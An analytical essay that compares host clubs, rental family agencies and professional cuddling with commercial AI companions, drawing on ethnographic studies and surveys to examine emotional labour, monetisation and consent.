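# What paid human companionship reveals about designing AI companions

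## The three trades, AI companions and the ideas used to compare them

Paid companionship is work in which a person sells the time, attention or touch that people usually get from relatives, friends and lovers. Hired mourners and ladies' companions did similar work long ago. Rental families, host clubs and professional cuddling are three modern forms. In each, someone has had to decide what the companion may promise or refuse, when the visit ends and what costs extra.

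Companies that run AI companions now face much the same questions. An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a company offers, or that a person uses, as a friend, partner or relative over many conversations. The software can generate declarations of love for thousands of people at once, at any hour, and someone has to decide whether it should. People in the human trades have dealt with questions like this through years of trial and error. Some of their rules protect clients and might suit software just as well. Others exist because workers get tired or get groped, and it is far from obvious what purpose those rules would serve when there is no worker. So each case of norm transfer, which means applying a rule from a human role to an AI system that fills the same role, needs its own justification.

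### The trades

A rental family agency supplies actors who stand in for relatives, friends or colleagues. Japan Efficiency Corporation, which had previously trained corporate employees, started the trade in the autumn of 1991, and Japan had about ten such agencies by 2009. Some clients want company for themselves. Others want other people to see the stand-in, such as wedding guests who might notice that the groom has brought nobody. In 2009 a Tokyo company called Office Agents charged ¥20,000 for each wedding guest, plus ¥5,000 if the guest sang or danced and ¥10,000 for a heartfelt speech. It supplied all thirty of the groom's guests at one second marriage, which comes to ¥600,000 at list price, excluding extras. In 2017 Family Romance was charging ¥8,000 an hour per actor, with a two-hour minimum, for actors to pose as friends in photographs. Most such jobs are over in an afternoon, but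 Yuichi Ishii, the founder of Family Romance, has also spoken of playing a girl's father with no end date.

In a host club, a woman pays to have a man drink with her, flatter her and flirt with her. She buys one evening at a time, though her connection with a host may last much longer. Clubs tend to charge little for a first visit and make their money on what regulars order, so there is no flat fee and no upper limit on the bill. Hosts carry some of the financial risk. In his review of *Staged Seduction*, Akiko Takeyama's 2016 book based on her fieldwork in Tokyo, David Leheny describes hosts who fall into debt to the club when customers don't pay their bills.

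Professional cuddlers sell non-sexual touch by the hour. The trade reached Britain around 2012 and spread in Europe a few years later, according to *Decoupling touch from sex*, a three-year online study of the business. A session usually involves hugs, massage and lying close together on cushions or a futon, in the practitioner's studio, a hotel room or the client's home. The clients are mostly men and the practitioners mostly women. The study quotes a 2015 *Wall Street Journal* article about a practitioner in New York State who charged $80 an hour, or up to $400 for a night. Clients commonly sign a contract that rules out kissing and sexual contact. Each of those clauses is a boundary rule, a stated limit on what worker and client may do, say, ask or expect.

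The unit of sale affects a worker's incentive to encourage a client's feelings. A cuddler sells by the hour and earns her $80 whether or not the client grows fond of her. Fondness may bring him back, but it may also cause trouble, so she may prefer to keep it in check. A host sells by the drink and earns more that same night if his client is in love with him, which gives him a reason to cultivate those feelings.

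### How AI companions earn money, and how many people use them

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, define AI companions as systems that offer social companionship, which may take the form of friendship, mentorship, family or romance. The definition fits products such as Replika, whose maker sells it as a companion, but it fits less neatly when somebody uses ChatGPT, a general assistant, as a confidante. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, separate the two cases because the operator (the business that sets the terms and takes the money) makes money differently in each. The operator of a companion product charges for the bond itself, while the operator of a general system collects subscriptions whether or not people use it for companionship, and may change the system for reasons unrelated to anyone's attachment to it.

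Companion apps mostly give away a basic version and charge for more. According to Eom and colleagues, users pay for better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content, and on Character.AI, where users create the characters, also for faster replies and no adverts. Some apps add an in-app currency, a shop or games. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps and found that one of them, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video advert every time the user opens a chat. Individual prices are low. App Pricing Lab's *Character AI*, a third-party record of the App Store listing, showed the paid tier at $9.99 and $94.99 in early 2026, presumably per month and per year, with packs of "Charms" from $0.99. If $9.99 is the monthly price, one hour with the New York cuddler cost as much as eight months of Character.AI's paid tier.

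Eom and colleagues argue that these companies sell continuity, meaning that the user pays to keep a relationship going. This is a little different from anything in the human trades. A woman who stops visiting her host loses his attention, but he doesn't forget her name just because she spends less. When an AI companion's memory is a paid feature, how much it remembers of the relationship depends on the user's plan.

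How many people use AI this way depends heavily on what counts. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives the broadest American figure: 27% of adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. But the survey counted seven purposes, including amusement, which two thirds of these users selected. The detailed results (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely (about 5% of online adults), 9% had used it for romantic chat (about 2%), and 31% considered their chatbot a friend (about 8%). These smaller groups still include many people, and they are more comparable to the clients of hosts and cuddlers.

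Most of this use probably happens outside the dedicated apps. More than half of the group named ChatGPT as the chatbot they used most, and 1% named Character.AI, although Rainie and Husser did not ask which chatbot people used for company. Companion use may be more common among younger people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. That figure isn't directly comparable with the American one because the survey covered different countries and asked a different question.

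### Emotional labour and bounded authenticity

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" for managing one's own felt or displayed emotions as part of a paid job, usually to produce a state of mind in someone else. People also manage their feelings at home, as when they try to look pleased with a present, but Hochschild thought it made a difference when an employer set the rules and sold the result. Her main case was flight attendants, whose airline trained them to be warm, supervised their warmth and advertised it.

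Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which workers show a feeling they don't have, from deep acting, in which they work themselves into having the feeling so that it shows naturally. Airline trainers encouraged deep acting when they asked flight attendants to picture the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as their guests. Suppose an agency sends a man to a wedding to pose as the groom's old university friend. He is surface acting if he beams through the speeches while thinking about his train home, and deep acting if he remembers a real friend's wedding until his eyes sting. The other guests may not see any difference, but Hochschild was concerned about the effect on the man himself. Constant faking is a strain, and workers who summon real feeling on demand can lose track of which feelings are their own.

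Both terms presuppose somebody who has feelings to hide or to summon. Whether AI systems have anything of the kind is an open question, but Hochschild's argument loses its usual basis either way, because no employee is worn out by having to be nice. Scripted intimacy, meaning closeness produced by set phrases, roles and routines that the operator or worker has prepared, carries over much more easily. The hired wedding guest has a cover story about university, and the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues examined have "background stories", though with the apps the customer can often write the script.

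Not all the affection that companions sell is faked, though. Elizabeth Bernstein, a sociologist who studied sex work, noticed that some middle-class escorts and their clients wanted more than a convincing performance. In the "girlfriend experience", the escort acts as a girlfriend would for the length of the booking and offers what Bernstein, quoted in *Decoupling touch from sex*, described as an "authentic, yet bounded, interpersonal connection". Bounded authenticity means offering some real feeling in a paid encounter, within limits that the payment sets. For example, a cuddler may like the man whose head is in her lap and be glad when he books again, but she still stops on the hour and doesn't give him her private number. He has no reason to take these limits as an insult. In Bernstein's account, the limits are even part of the attraction, because once the fee is paid, neither person owes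 the other anything, including a call the next day.

AI companions fit this idea badly in two ways. Nobody can currently say whether they have any real feeling to offer. They also lack the natural limits of a human worker, who has other clients, needs sleep and leaves when the booked hour ends. A subscriber can talk to an AI companion at any time, for as long as they like, unless the operator sets limits.

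### Does payment spoil intimacy?

Many people feel that there is something wrong with paid companionship, whether a person or an AI provides it. The economic sociologist Viviana Zelizer called the idea behind this feeling the "hostile worlds" view. According to this view, intimacy and commerce are separate spheres that damage each other when they mix, because money makes affection calculating and affection makes business biased and inefficient.

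The philosopher Michael Sandel gives one of the better arguments for a version of it in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). He observes that a hired friend is not the same as a real one, because the payment dissolves what the buyer wanted. He also discusses wedding toasts ordered from a website. A bought toast may move everyone in the room, but it would lose much of its value if they learned where it came from, so its success seems to depend on deception. The same objection applies to Office Agents' ¥10,000 speech.

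Zelizer replies in *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005) that people mix money and intimacy constantly and are rather skilled at it. Parents give their daughter an allowance and the babysitter an hourly wage, and no one in the house confuses the two. A man who buys his date dinner is courting her, but if he left her the same sum in cash, she would think he was paying for her company. On this account, people match forms of payment to kinds of relationship and use payment partly to mark the boundaries between them, so the presence of money alone determines very little about a relationship. People quarrel when someone gets the match wrong or when they disagree about which relationship they are in.

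Zelizer is surely right about how people behave. Her account is less helpful for judging when an arrangement is bad even though the people in it understand it well. A host's client may know exactly what the champagne costs and still be in a bad arrangement. Sandel's argument works for some goods and fails for others. A friend's speech is worth having largely because he chose to give it, so buying it defeats the purpose. A cuddler's client also knows he has paid, but there is no obvious reason why the hug should relax him any less. Whether an AI companion is more like the speech or the hug depends on what the user wants from it. Someone who wants to talk through a bad day loses little if the listener is a product, but someone who wants to be chosen may be paying for something that can't be bought.

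Chen and Hiniker come close to the hostile worlds view when they write that people ideally invest in each other "freely and without expectation of payment". But they worry mainly that the operator's interests can diverge from the user's, because the operator profits when the user puts more into the relationship. They point out that online dating has the same problem. Match Group, a dating company, had sent people teasers along the lines of "someone likes you" to get them to return or subscribe. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained an order that restricted deceptive advertising and required clearer disclosures and easier cancellation, but it did not object to companies making money from romance.

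Much therefore depends on the commercial frame, the shared understanding that the closeness is a paid service. The trades differ in who shares it. A cuddler and her client have both agreed to it in writing. A host's client knows that she is paying, but part of his skill is making that easy to forget. At a wedding with rented guests, the groom knows that the guests are paid, but the bride's parents may not.

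With an AI companion, the frame is split. The user has seen the payment page, but the character in the chat speaks as a lover or a friend and rarely as a product. Some users keep the frame in mind. One person who wrote to the Imagining the Digital Future Center said that AI doesn't care about its user but is good at making the user feel that it does, and added, "That's what it is paid to do." The money actually goes to a company that doesn't appear in the conversation, and a user can know that the companion is software without thinking about the company.

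### What different kinds of evidence can show

Fieldwork, in which a researcher spends months inside a club or among its workers, can show how rules operate in practice, including unwritten ones. Interviews show how workers and clients explain their behaviour, but those explanations are not always the real reasons for it. Leheny wonders whether Takeyama's informants were telling her stories they wanted to believe about themselves. Recruitment also matters. Eom and colleagues found their 20 interviewees in Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship, and acknowledge that this favours reflective, articulate users. Worker testimony, in the press or in court, can expose practices an operator would prefer to hide, though the people who come forward often have a grievance.

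Contracts and codes of conduct show exactly what an operator formally permits, but not whether anyone complies. Surveys show how common something is, but they are weak evidence about its causes. For example, Gallup's researchers, whom Gault quotes, said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI companions or AI companions make them lonely.

An audit shows what a product does when someone uses it in a set way. Rauh and colleagues signed up to each app, explored the free version, bought a small amount of in-app currency and a subscription, then cancelled, and recorded the screens for researchers to annotate. These recordings can show that a feature exists, but not how it affects people who use it for a year. Experiments can show cause and effect because they randomly assign people to different versions of a companion, but they seldom run longer than a few weeks. Laws show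 which practices legislators thought bad enough to forbid, and once a law is in force, researchers can see how operators respond to it.

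## Host clubs: what fieldwork found about selling romance

The fullest account of how a host club works is Akiko Takeyama's *The Art of Seduction and Affect Economy* (2008), the doctoral dissertation behind *Staged Seduction*. Takeyama, an anthropologist, did sixteen months of fieldwork in Tokyo between 2003 and 2005. She first visited five clubs in the red-light district of Kabuki-chō and two in wealthier Roppongi, each at the cheap rate for newcomers. She then settled at one Kabuki-chō club, which she calls Fantasy and which employed more than 90 hosts. For four months she went there almost every night and sat in the corner where hosts waited for their customers. As the hosts got used to her, they invited her to their tables and out to restaurants afterwards. She also interviewed customers, some of them alone and away from the club, and found that hosts and customers often disagreed about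 their relationships.

Fantasy ran two shifts, and the club let her attend only the first. Until 1 a.m. the customers were company owners, landlords, widows, housewives, nurses and office workers, mostly in their late twenties to early forties. After 1 a.m., when the law required host clubs to be shut, they were mainly young hostesses and sex workers. Missing the second shift leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because the late customers were younger and some already worked in a trade where a woman can quickly raise a lot of money for a host, though doing so harms her considerably.

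Takeyama calls her book, *Staged Seduction*, an "affective ethnography", and she treats her own feelings in the club as evidence. One night in 2004, a 23-year-old host called Shin stopped her in the street and talked her into a visit. At the table he whispered in her ear and let his knee rest against hers, and she noticed she was becoming attracted to him even as she worked out what he was doing. Later she watched for his texts. An interview could hardly have captured this, and it suggests that knowing the technique is not much protection against it. But she had spent ¥5,000 (about $50) and had her thesis to return to, so we can learn little from her evening about what it is like to have spent one's savings.

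The two published versions of the evening also describe different clubs. In the dissertation, Shin works at Fantasy, a basement with gold chandeliers and painted sphinxes. In *Staged Seduction*, he works at "Orion", which has white walls and red leather sofas. Anthropologists routinely disguise people and places to protect them, but a reader can't tell which other details have changed.

### From the first visit to the tab

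Host clubs make their money through romance sales, which means using a customer's romantic feelings to get her to spend. The process is slow and starts with a discounted first visit. Takeyama paid ¥5,000 for a table, a bottle of cheap spirits and some water, which would normally have cost over ¥20,000. Various hosts come to the table to introduce themselves so that the newcomer can find one she likes, and they learn about her as they talk. Takeyama's hosts asked where she lived, whether it was a house or a flat, how many rooms it had and which sweets she had eaten that day. She thought they were trying to gauge her income, since department-store sweets would suggest a richer woman than supermarket sweets.

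If the customer comes back, she designates one host as hers, and the club doesn't let her switch to another. Lisa, a divorced mother of two, picked a young host more or less at random at a suburban club and soon found that she preferred his older colleague Koji. She had to wait three months to switch, until her first host quit. The rule binds only the customer, and a host may have as many customers as he can manage. It gives him a reason to invest in her, because whatever she spends from then on counts towards his sales.

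Much of that investment happens outside the club. After closing time Shin took Takeyama to a bar and insisted on paying the ¥4,000 bill. Other hosts later told her this was a technique. In Japan a man traditionally pays on a date, so picking up a small bill makes a sales call look like a date. A customer in her fifties told Takeyama that her host must think she was special, because he had invited her to dinner and paid. Dinner costs very little compared with the bills at the club, but it makes the relationship seem less commercial.

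Hosts keep in touch with customers by phone between visits. Shin's first messages to Takeyama used her name and asked about her research. Within days he was sending her the same general messages he sent all his customers, and he stopped once she had permission to do her research without his help and was no longer likely to become a customer. Yoshi, a 24-year-old who had been the top seller at a club in Osaka, would ring a customer to say he was worried because he hadn't seen her lately, and ask her to just show her face. If he was desperate, he told her that his sales for the month were a bit short and that she was the only person he could ask.

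He had reason to be desperate, because Fantasy ranked its hosts by monthly sales, which determined their pay and even their working hours. The sales chart hung near the locker room with the top sellers' names at eye level, and the club updated it every day in the last week of the month. Beginners arrived at 6:30 to sweep the floor and clean the toilets, while the top sellers came at nine, usually with a customer. One new host, Hide, earned a fixed ¥4,000 a night, and the club fined hosts ¥5,000 if they had no customer on a Sunday. Top hosts made $10,000 to $20,000 a month, and lower-ranking ones typically made less than $2,000. Nearly a third of new hosts left within six months.

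The rankings affect customers as well. Nakamura Usagi, a well-known writer, reportedly spent ¥15 million at host clubs in 2001. In a newspaper interview that Takeyama quotes, she said she projected herself onto her host and felt her own value rise with his rank. For a customer like that, buying a bottle in the last week of the month is also a way to help raise her host's rank.

Jealousy helps to sell drinks. Daisuke, a top-ten host, had noticed that a customer spends less if her host sits with her all evening, because she feels sure of him. So he would leave her with his helpers for a while. She would begin to wonder whose table he was at, and she could bring him back by ordering another bottle. If she didn't work this out, the helpers suggested it. Daisuke once spent ¥100,000 on a summer kimono to match the one his customer Fumi would wear to a fireworks display, and that night she ordered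 a ¥600,000 bottle of whisky. Another customer, Yuki, spent about $10,000 a month at Fantasy, much of it on expensive wine and spirits, although she didn't drink. The operator of an AI companion would have to invent the scarcity that Daisuke created by moving to another table.

Finally, a regular who can't pay may be able to run up a tab. Under the usual arrangement, called *urikake*, the club lets her drink now and settle later, often early the next month. Her host is liable for the debt, which is how the hosts in Leheny's review of *Staged Seduction* came to owe their clubs money. Credit lets a customer spend more than the cash she has with her. It also makes the host, whom she may be in love with, a creditor who knows where she lives and what she does for a living. The club has passed most of the risk on to two people who can less afford it. Japan outlawed some forms of romance sales in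 2025.

### What hosts say and what they avoid saying

Hosts study and rehearse their lines and mannerisms. The celebrity host Yoritomo, whose best-selling book Takeyama discusses, practised his walk, posture and pauses in front of a mirror until they looked natural. Yoshi read women's magazines and watched television dramas aimed at middle-aged women to learn what would please them. He would look up at the stars and tell a customer that, with so many men and women on earth, fate must have brought the two of them together. He admitted he would be far too embarrassed to say this in ordinary life. Some hosts copy a customer's gestures, tone of voice and drinking pace so she feels they are alike.

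Hosts told Takeyama that they deliberately follow compliments with teasing, because praise alone can annoy or disgust a customer. If they lift her up and then drop her gently, they said, she goes home with a pleasant aftertaste. One of Shin's helpers had asked Takeyama whether anyone had told her that she looked like a television announcer, which is high praise in Japan. He then explained that he meant the kind on a local station, lovable but not quite sophisticated. Everyone laughed, including Takeyama.

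Much of the scripted intimacy in the club is public knowledge. Takeyama found that back issues of the women's magazine *an.an* recommended to its readers several of the moves that hosts had used on her, such as sitting side by side at a counter and touching an arm or a knee as if by accident. Joy Hendry, an anthropologist who reviewed *Staged Seduction* for *Times Higher Education*, thinks that most people in the clubs recognise the flattery and play along with it. That is plausible for the compliments, but less so for the larger suggestion that this particular host has come to care about this particular customer.

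Hosts rarely state that suggestion outright. Shin told Takeyama, who was studying for a doctorate, that he liked intelligent women. Other hosts say "You are my type", or that they like a woman like her, and leave her to draw the conclusion, so if she is wrong, the host hasn't quite lied. Hosts are similarly indirect about money. Yoshi avoided telling customers to come or to order, partly because he didn't want to be in their debt. It also meant that if a customer complained about what she had spent, he could answer that he had never asked her to and it was her own decision. Takeyama suggests that the vagueness also keeps hosts out of legal trouble, because the customer always appears to have acted freely.

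This makes the practice hard to regulate by banning particular sentences. For example, a rule against saying "I love you" to a customer would have prohibited almost nothing Shin said.

### How hosts talk about their own honesty

Hosts were surprisingly frank with Takeyama about all this. Their word for what they do translates as "pseudo-romance". Daisuke said he liked Fumi as a customer and as a person, but not as a woman. He acted as her boyfriend because a boyfriend can ask for financial support. Hikaru's best customer was Sachiko, a widow in her forties who had spent more than ¥70 million of her husband's insurance money in three years. He felt grateful to her and sometimes felt bad about what he was doing, but he wasn't attracted to her. He said that sympathy was a dead end for a host and that he had to remember it was a job.

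The hosts dealt with this in several ways. Hikaru told himself that he worked hard to please Sachiko and took her money in return. Others said that they sold dreams and that customers wanted them to. Ryu, a veteran, more bluntly described hosting as getting women to fall in love and spend money, and thought that the talk of dreams was how hosts preferred to put it. But he had one firm rule, never to force a customer to come, because, he said, "Coercive measures never work."

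Hosts drew their most careful distinctions about sex. Most agreed that it was hard to keep a rich customer without it. If a customer spent at least ¥1 million a month, Yoshi would sleep with her when she asked. He called himself a "pillow host", the trade's term for a host who sleeps with customers, but said he wasn't a sex worker, because he also offered other things and set his own criteria. Mr Minami, 55, who had been a top host thirty years earlier, thought all hosts did more or less the same thing for money and needed such justifications to cope with guilt and shame.

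The club gave its hosts little encouragement to have scruples. Its owner had covered the wall of the men's toilet with handwritten advice, next to a list of fines. He wrote that all money was equally honourable, wherever it came from, and that a host without customers should take advantage of even his own girlfriend. None of the posted rules Takeyama quotes forbids hosts to deceive a customer or let her ruin herself. The rules on display at Fantasy protected the club's income, while the hosts used their own rules mainly to protect themselves.

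Hosts may have admitted so much to the researcher because she was good at getting people to talk, as Leheny believes. A host who says he feels nothing for his customer also gets to look like a skilled professional in control of the situation. Hosts who had fallen for a customer, which by their own account sometimes happened, may have been less willing to say so.

### Do hosts and customers seduce each other?

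Takeyama argues that seduction in host clubs goes both ways, whereas newspapers and television tend to present the clubs as places where cynical men fleece foolish women. She uses "seduction" to mean getting another person to act, apparently of their own free will, in a way that serves both your ends and theirs. The host seduces the customer with his attention and looks, while she seduces him with her spending and, because she too wants to be desired, with her clothes and manner. The club also seduces the host by persuading him that one rich customer could make his fortune.

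The host and the customer keep the relationship going because each imagines a future. The host pictures owning a club, and the customer may picture a marriage, a younger self or the gratitude of a man she has helped to succeed. In *Staged Seduction*, Takeyama points out that neither can tell what an early meeting is worth, because its value depends on what comes later. Shin couldn't know whether she would ever spend money on him, and she couldn't know whether he liked her, which gave them both a reason to carry on.

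Some of the customers Takeyama studied fit this picture closely. Yuki, a 46-year-old married mother of three, told her host Ken that she was single and owned a company. She had picked him because he ranked near the top. She gave up smoking because he disliked it, and she played the weak woman because she thought men treated women better that way. She didn't love him, and she believed that most women in the club were in love with their own attractive selves. Fumi was convinced that Daisuke loved her, but she preferred his friend, whom a girlfriend of hers had already designated. Takeyama says in the University of Kansas press release *Book examines commodification of feelings, love in Tokyo's host clubs* (2016) that women value the romance even though they know it isn't real, because the attention reassures them about ageing.

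Yuki's case gives little cause for worry, because she was rich, knew what she was buying, and was lying as much as Ken was. But the argument also has to cover Akemi.

Akemi was in her early forties when Takeyama met her. Some years earlier she had left her husband, a former host, after falling in love with a younger host called Seiya. He told her that he could admit only to her that he was short of his sales target. He dreamed of opening his own club, and she became a sex worker to help him do it and in the hope of marrying him. Over eight years she spent about ¥100 million on him, an average of roughly ¥1 million a month. She recalled earning $5,000 one month and spending $3,000 of it on him, then earning $10,000 the next and spending $8,000, so the extra $5,000 all went to him. In the end he opened his club and left her. When Takeyama interviewed her, she had no savings, lived in a one-room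 flat and was still doing sex work.

She said she didn't regret it, because Seiya had never asked her for the money and she had given it mainly to satisfy herself. Yoshi kept almost exactly this defence ready for customers who complained. The woman may well have been right that it was her choice. But someone who relies on another person so heavily that it uses up her income and determines her work is emotionally dependent, and Seiya had encouraged that reliance for eight years.

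Both of them had invested in a future, but only he got the one he hoped for. He knew whether he loved her and how much his other customers were spending, while she had to guess at his feelings and try to outspend the others. He was also building sales, a reputation and eventually a business that he could keep, whereas she was buying champagne. Takeyama calls the exchange asymmetric, and thinks that the host's skills tend to undermine the power that a customer's money gives her. So "mutual seduction" is a fair description of how the two behave towards each other, but it is a poor way to predict who will get hurt.

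Hosting also had serious drawbacks for the hosts. Hide was making about two thirds of what he had earned as a computer salesman. Mr Minami earned about $2,200 a month and had little savings and no pension. Many hosts had liver trouble, stomach ulcers or depression. One former top host, Akira, gave up hosting because a customer who loved him had provided him with a flat and a bar. Once she had him to herself, she stopped trying to please him, and when she ended the relationship he lost both the flat and the bar and went back to the club. His power over her had depended on his performing at the club for other women as well. The club was in a much safer position. It treated hosts as self-employed, so it paid nothing towards their pensions or health insurance, and it collected its share of the bill whether or not hosts and customers got what they hoped for.

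It's unclear how many customers end up like Akemi. *Commodified Romance in A Tokyo Host Club*, a conference paper that Takeyama gave during the fieldwork, describes her case as typical of customers in long relationships with hosts, but the dissertation presents it as extreme. The paper had just described how Akemi came to see her host as a real boyfriend, so Takeyama may have meant that only this belief was typical. Both descriptions could be true if many women believe in the romance but few pay as much for it as Akemi did. Participant observation can't show how many women do either, and by Takeyama's estimates, Fantasy employed fewer than 2% of the roughly 5,000 hosts in Kabuki-chō.

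Takeyama's sample probably also leans towards satisfied customers. She met Megumi, Yuki and Akemi through their current hosts or a host's helper, and a host is unlikely to introduce a researcher to a woman who is angry with him. Women who had run out of money or become disillusioned had already stopped going to the clubs. Many of the sums are also self-reported, and near the end of the fieldwork Yuki announced that everything she did was a performance and a lie, which left Takeyama wondering what she had been collecting. Her fieldwork establishes that some customers are ruined and shows in detail how it happens. Estimating how often it happens would require a count of all customers to compare with records of debts and complaints.

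### Hostess clubs and the limits workers set

Japan has far more experience with the reverse arrangement, in which men pay for women's company. Anne Allison, an American anthropologist, worked as a hostess for four months in 1981 in an expensive Tokyo club and described it in *Nightwork* (1994). She poured drinks, lit cigarettes and laughed at jokes about her body. Her customers were mostly white-collar men whose companies paid the bill, and she concluded that the evening was chiefly about the men's relations with one another. The hostess flattered them in front of their colleagues and gave them something to banter about. She had to take sexual remarks and some touching in good humour, but the club didn't sell sex, and the men generally didn't expect the talk to lead to it.

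Who pays matters a great deal here. An employer that pays for hostesses wants loyal staff and contented clients, and it has no reason to pay for a manager to fall in love. At Fantasy the customer paid for herself, so nobody else was monitoring her spending.

For *Illicit Flirtations* (2011), the sociologist Rhacel Parreñas worked for three months in a working-class hostess club in Tokyo and interviewed 56 Filipina hostesses. The US State Department had described such women as victims of large-scale sex trafficking. Parreñas found none who had been forced into prostitution, but she found other kinds of coercion. Brokers held back wages until the end of a contract, and visa rules tied a woman to one employer, so leaving a bad club meant leaving Japan or staying illegally. Within those constraints, the women decided for themselves how far to go with customers. Some thought any sex for money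 immoral, some accepted it in certain relationships, and others saw nothing wrong with it. Clubs pressured them to go further, for example by requiring them to go on dates with customers before work.

Allison and Parreñas did the job themselves, whereas Takeyama sat with the customers or with the hosts. That may be partly why their books are so informative about what a worker puts up with, and hers about what it feels like to be the target. The workers in all three studies had clear ideas about touch and sex. Yoshi could name his limit to the yen, but he and his colleagues had nothing nearly so definite about how much they would let a customer believe, or how much they would let her spend because she believed it. An AI companion has no body, so the limits on touch and sex, which these workers had thought through most carefully, apply to it least.

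## Rental families: a famous trade with unreliable evidence

Takeyama watched hosts at work for months, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a rental family agency. Most of what outsiders know about the trade therefore comes from journalists, who have relied heavily on what the agencies told them. Such evidence would be weak in any industry, and it is weaker here because these agencies make their living by coaching people to pass as somebody else.

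### From Japan Efficiency to *Rental Family*

The Los Angeles Times' *Want a Family?*, from May 1992, is a good early account of the trade. Satsuki Oiwa, the president of Japan Efficiency, got the idea of renting out relatives from her training work for companies such as Yamaha and Sony, where she kept hearing complaints about unhappy relationships. Less than a year after she began, she had served 21 clients and had 84 more on a waiting list. More than half of her clients were older couples. A 70-year-old widow paid $1,125 for a three-hour visit from a stand-in daughter, son-in-law and two-year-old grandson, because her real daughter was too busy to see her regularly. The firm also supplied people for clients to scold, and "maids" who carried a housewife's shopping and cooed over the clothes she tried on.

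Oiwa said she had accepted only 12 of 407 applicants. The reporter watched trainees at the firm's headquarters. A trainer told them to take special care over the greeting, when the client has the most doubts about letting strangers in, and the goodbye, when she decides whether she has spent her money well. They were to call an elderly man "father", never "grandfather", to make him feel younger. Two trainees then acted out the reunion of a father and daughter after five years apart, and both became misty-eyed, which sounds like deep acting.

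Six months of this training cost $3,700. A stand-in earned $188 for a three-hour job, so would have needed about twenty jobs to earn back the fee. Oiwa's firm also said that nobody could work as a rented relative without at least two years' training, although it had been renting out relatives for less than one. Perhaps the first stand-ins had trained in its older corporate courses. Otherwise, the requirement was only planned and the firm was not yet following it.

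Later agencies seem to charge less. The widow paid $375 for each stand-in, including the toddler. In Afar's *The Incredibly True Story of Renting a Friend in Tokyo*, the journalist Chris Colin describes paying about $115 for two hours with a rented friend from an agency called Client Partners. According to a November 2025 Associated Press story in the Taipei Times, Heart Project, which Ryuichi Ichinokawa founded nearly two decades earlier, charged ¥9,800 ($63) for a couple of hours in an easy role and ¥20,000 to ¥30,000 per person for a more elaborate one.

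The size of the trade is hard to establish. The Associated Press interviewed Ichinokawa because of *Rental Family*, a 2025 film about an American actor who works for a Tokyo agency. The film's director, Hikari, found hundreds of companies offering rental families "or similar services". Tokyo Weekender, a magazine for foreign residents, also gives a figure in the hundreds, but for rental family companies alone.

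The rental-family trade may be tiny if it includes only agencies that send out actors as relatives, but it may be large if it also includes odd-jobs services whose clients want company. Mari Yamamoto, who plays one of the agency's workers in the film *Rental Family*, did her research at a women-only service of this kind, which avoids the term "rental family" because clients would find it shameful. She described the work to Jake Adelstein in the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's *Rental Family actor Mari Yamamoto says...* (2026). A client books an hour to have an air-conditioner filter changed, which takes five minutes, and then wants to talk. Some elderly clients ask a worker to sleep in the next room so that they can hear somebody breathing.

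### Who knows that the relative is an actor

Agencies sell very different things under the name of a rental family, and the most important difference is who has agreed to the performance.

The widow in 1992 knew that her visitors were stand-ins. So did a 75-year-old woman who, with her husband, rented a "second son" and his family because she wanted to touch a baby's skin again. She said afterwards that she had "no feeling that they were strangers", and she discussed the visit with her real son, who didn't object. For clients like these, the visit is a bit like a play in which they have a part. They can stop by not booking again, and any real warmth the stand-in feels stays within the limits of bounded authenticity. Some clients don't want anyone to play a role. Shoji Morimoto, who hires himself out as a "rental person who does nothing", has described waving a client off from a railway platform.

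Clients who know from the start that a friend is rented can still forget it. Colin rented three friends in one week, and over dinner with the last of them, a furniture salesman called Yusuke, he forgot that Yusuke was working until Yusuke turned down a drink because he was on duty. Forgetting did Colin no harm, but it might harm a lonelier client who met the same friend every fortnight, so workers have reason to remind clients now and then that the relationship is paid. In VICE's *The Women You Can Rent as Your BFF*, Aki, who works for Client Partners, says she warns her clients that she and they aren't friends.

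Consent is harder to establish when the client hires a stand-in to present to other people. Colin describes a 35-year-old man, whom he calls Hayato, whose parents were pressing him to marry. Hayato hired Miyabi, a Client Partners worker, to play an employee who had fallen in love with him. They rehearsed in cafés, the parents believed them, and the couple became "engaged". Hayato and Miyabi had agreed to this, but his parents had not, and he had no authority to agree for them.

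How much this matters depends on what people do with the false belief. Aki once spent a day posing as the girlfriend of a student whose grandmother had weeks to live. The grandmother had no decisions to make about Aki, and she may have died happier. But a Heart Project client wrote to thank the woman who had played her mother, because her boyfriend "kept saying, 'What a great mom.'" He may well have been deciding whether to marry into that family. Ichinokawa has also gone to a hospital posing as the husband of a woman having fertility treatment. If the staff wanted a husband there to consent to the treatment, they were misled about having that consent.

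A defender of the trade could reply that the audience sometimes asks for something it has no right to. *The Precarity of Those Without Anyone to Depend Upon* (Allison, 2026) describes a 69-year-old pharmacist with a brain tumour whose hospital refused to schedule urgent surgery unless a relative accompanied her. She had only an immobile mother and some distant relatives who lived far away. The essay doesn't discuss rented relatives, but someone in that position would understandably want one. The hospital's rule seems worse than the lie of passing off a rented relative as a real one. Even so, a rented niece would be a poor person for the surgeon to consult if something went wrong.

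The most troubling job is playing a parent to a child who doesn't know the parent is hired. In a 2017 magazine interview, Ishii, the founder of Family Romance, said he was the only father a 12-year-old girl had ever known. Her mother had hired him because other children bullied the girl for not having a father. Unless the mother told her the truth, he would have to play her father at her wedding and later a grandfather. He called this the company's biggest problem and said he asked every client whether she was prepared to keep up the lie.

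Parents normally consent on a child's behalf, but here the mother is deceiving the girl about who her father is, and the girl can't decline or cancel the service. The arrangement also depends on the mother's income. Family Romance's marketing page, *Family Stand-in Service in Japan*, lists stand-in fathers from ¥20,000 and offers the same man "long-term as a child grows up". One visit a month would cost at least ¥240,000 a year. If the mother lost her job, the man the girl believes is her father would stop coming, and no one could honestly explain why without revealing the lie.

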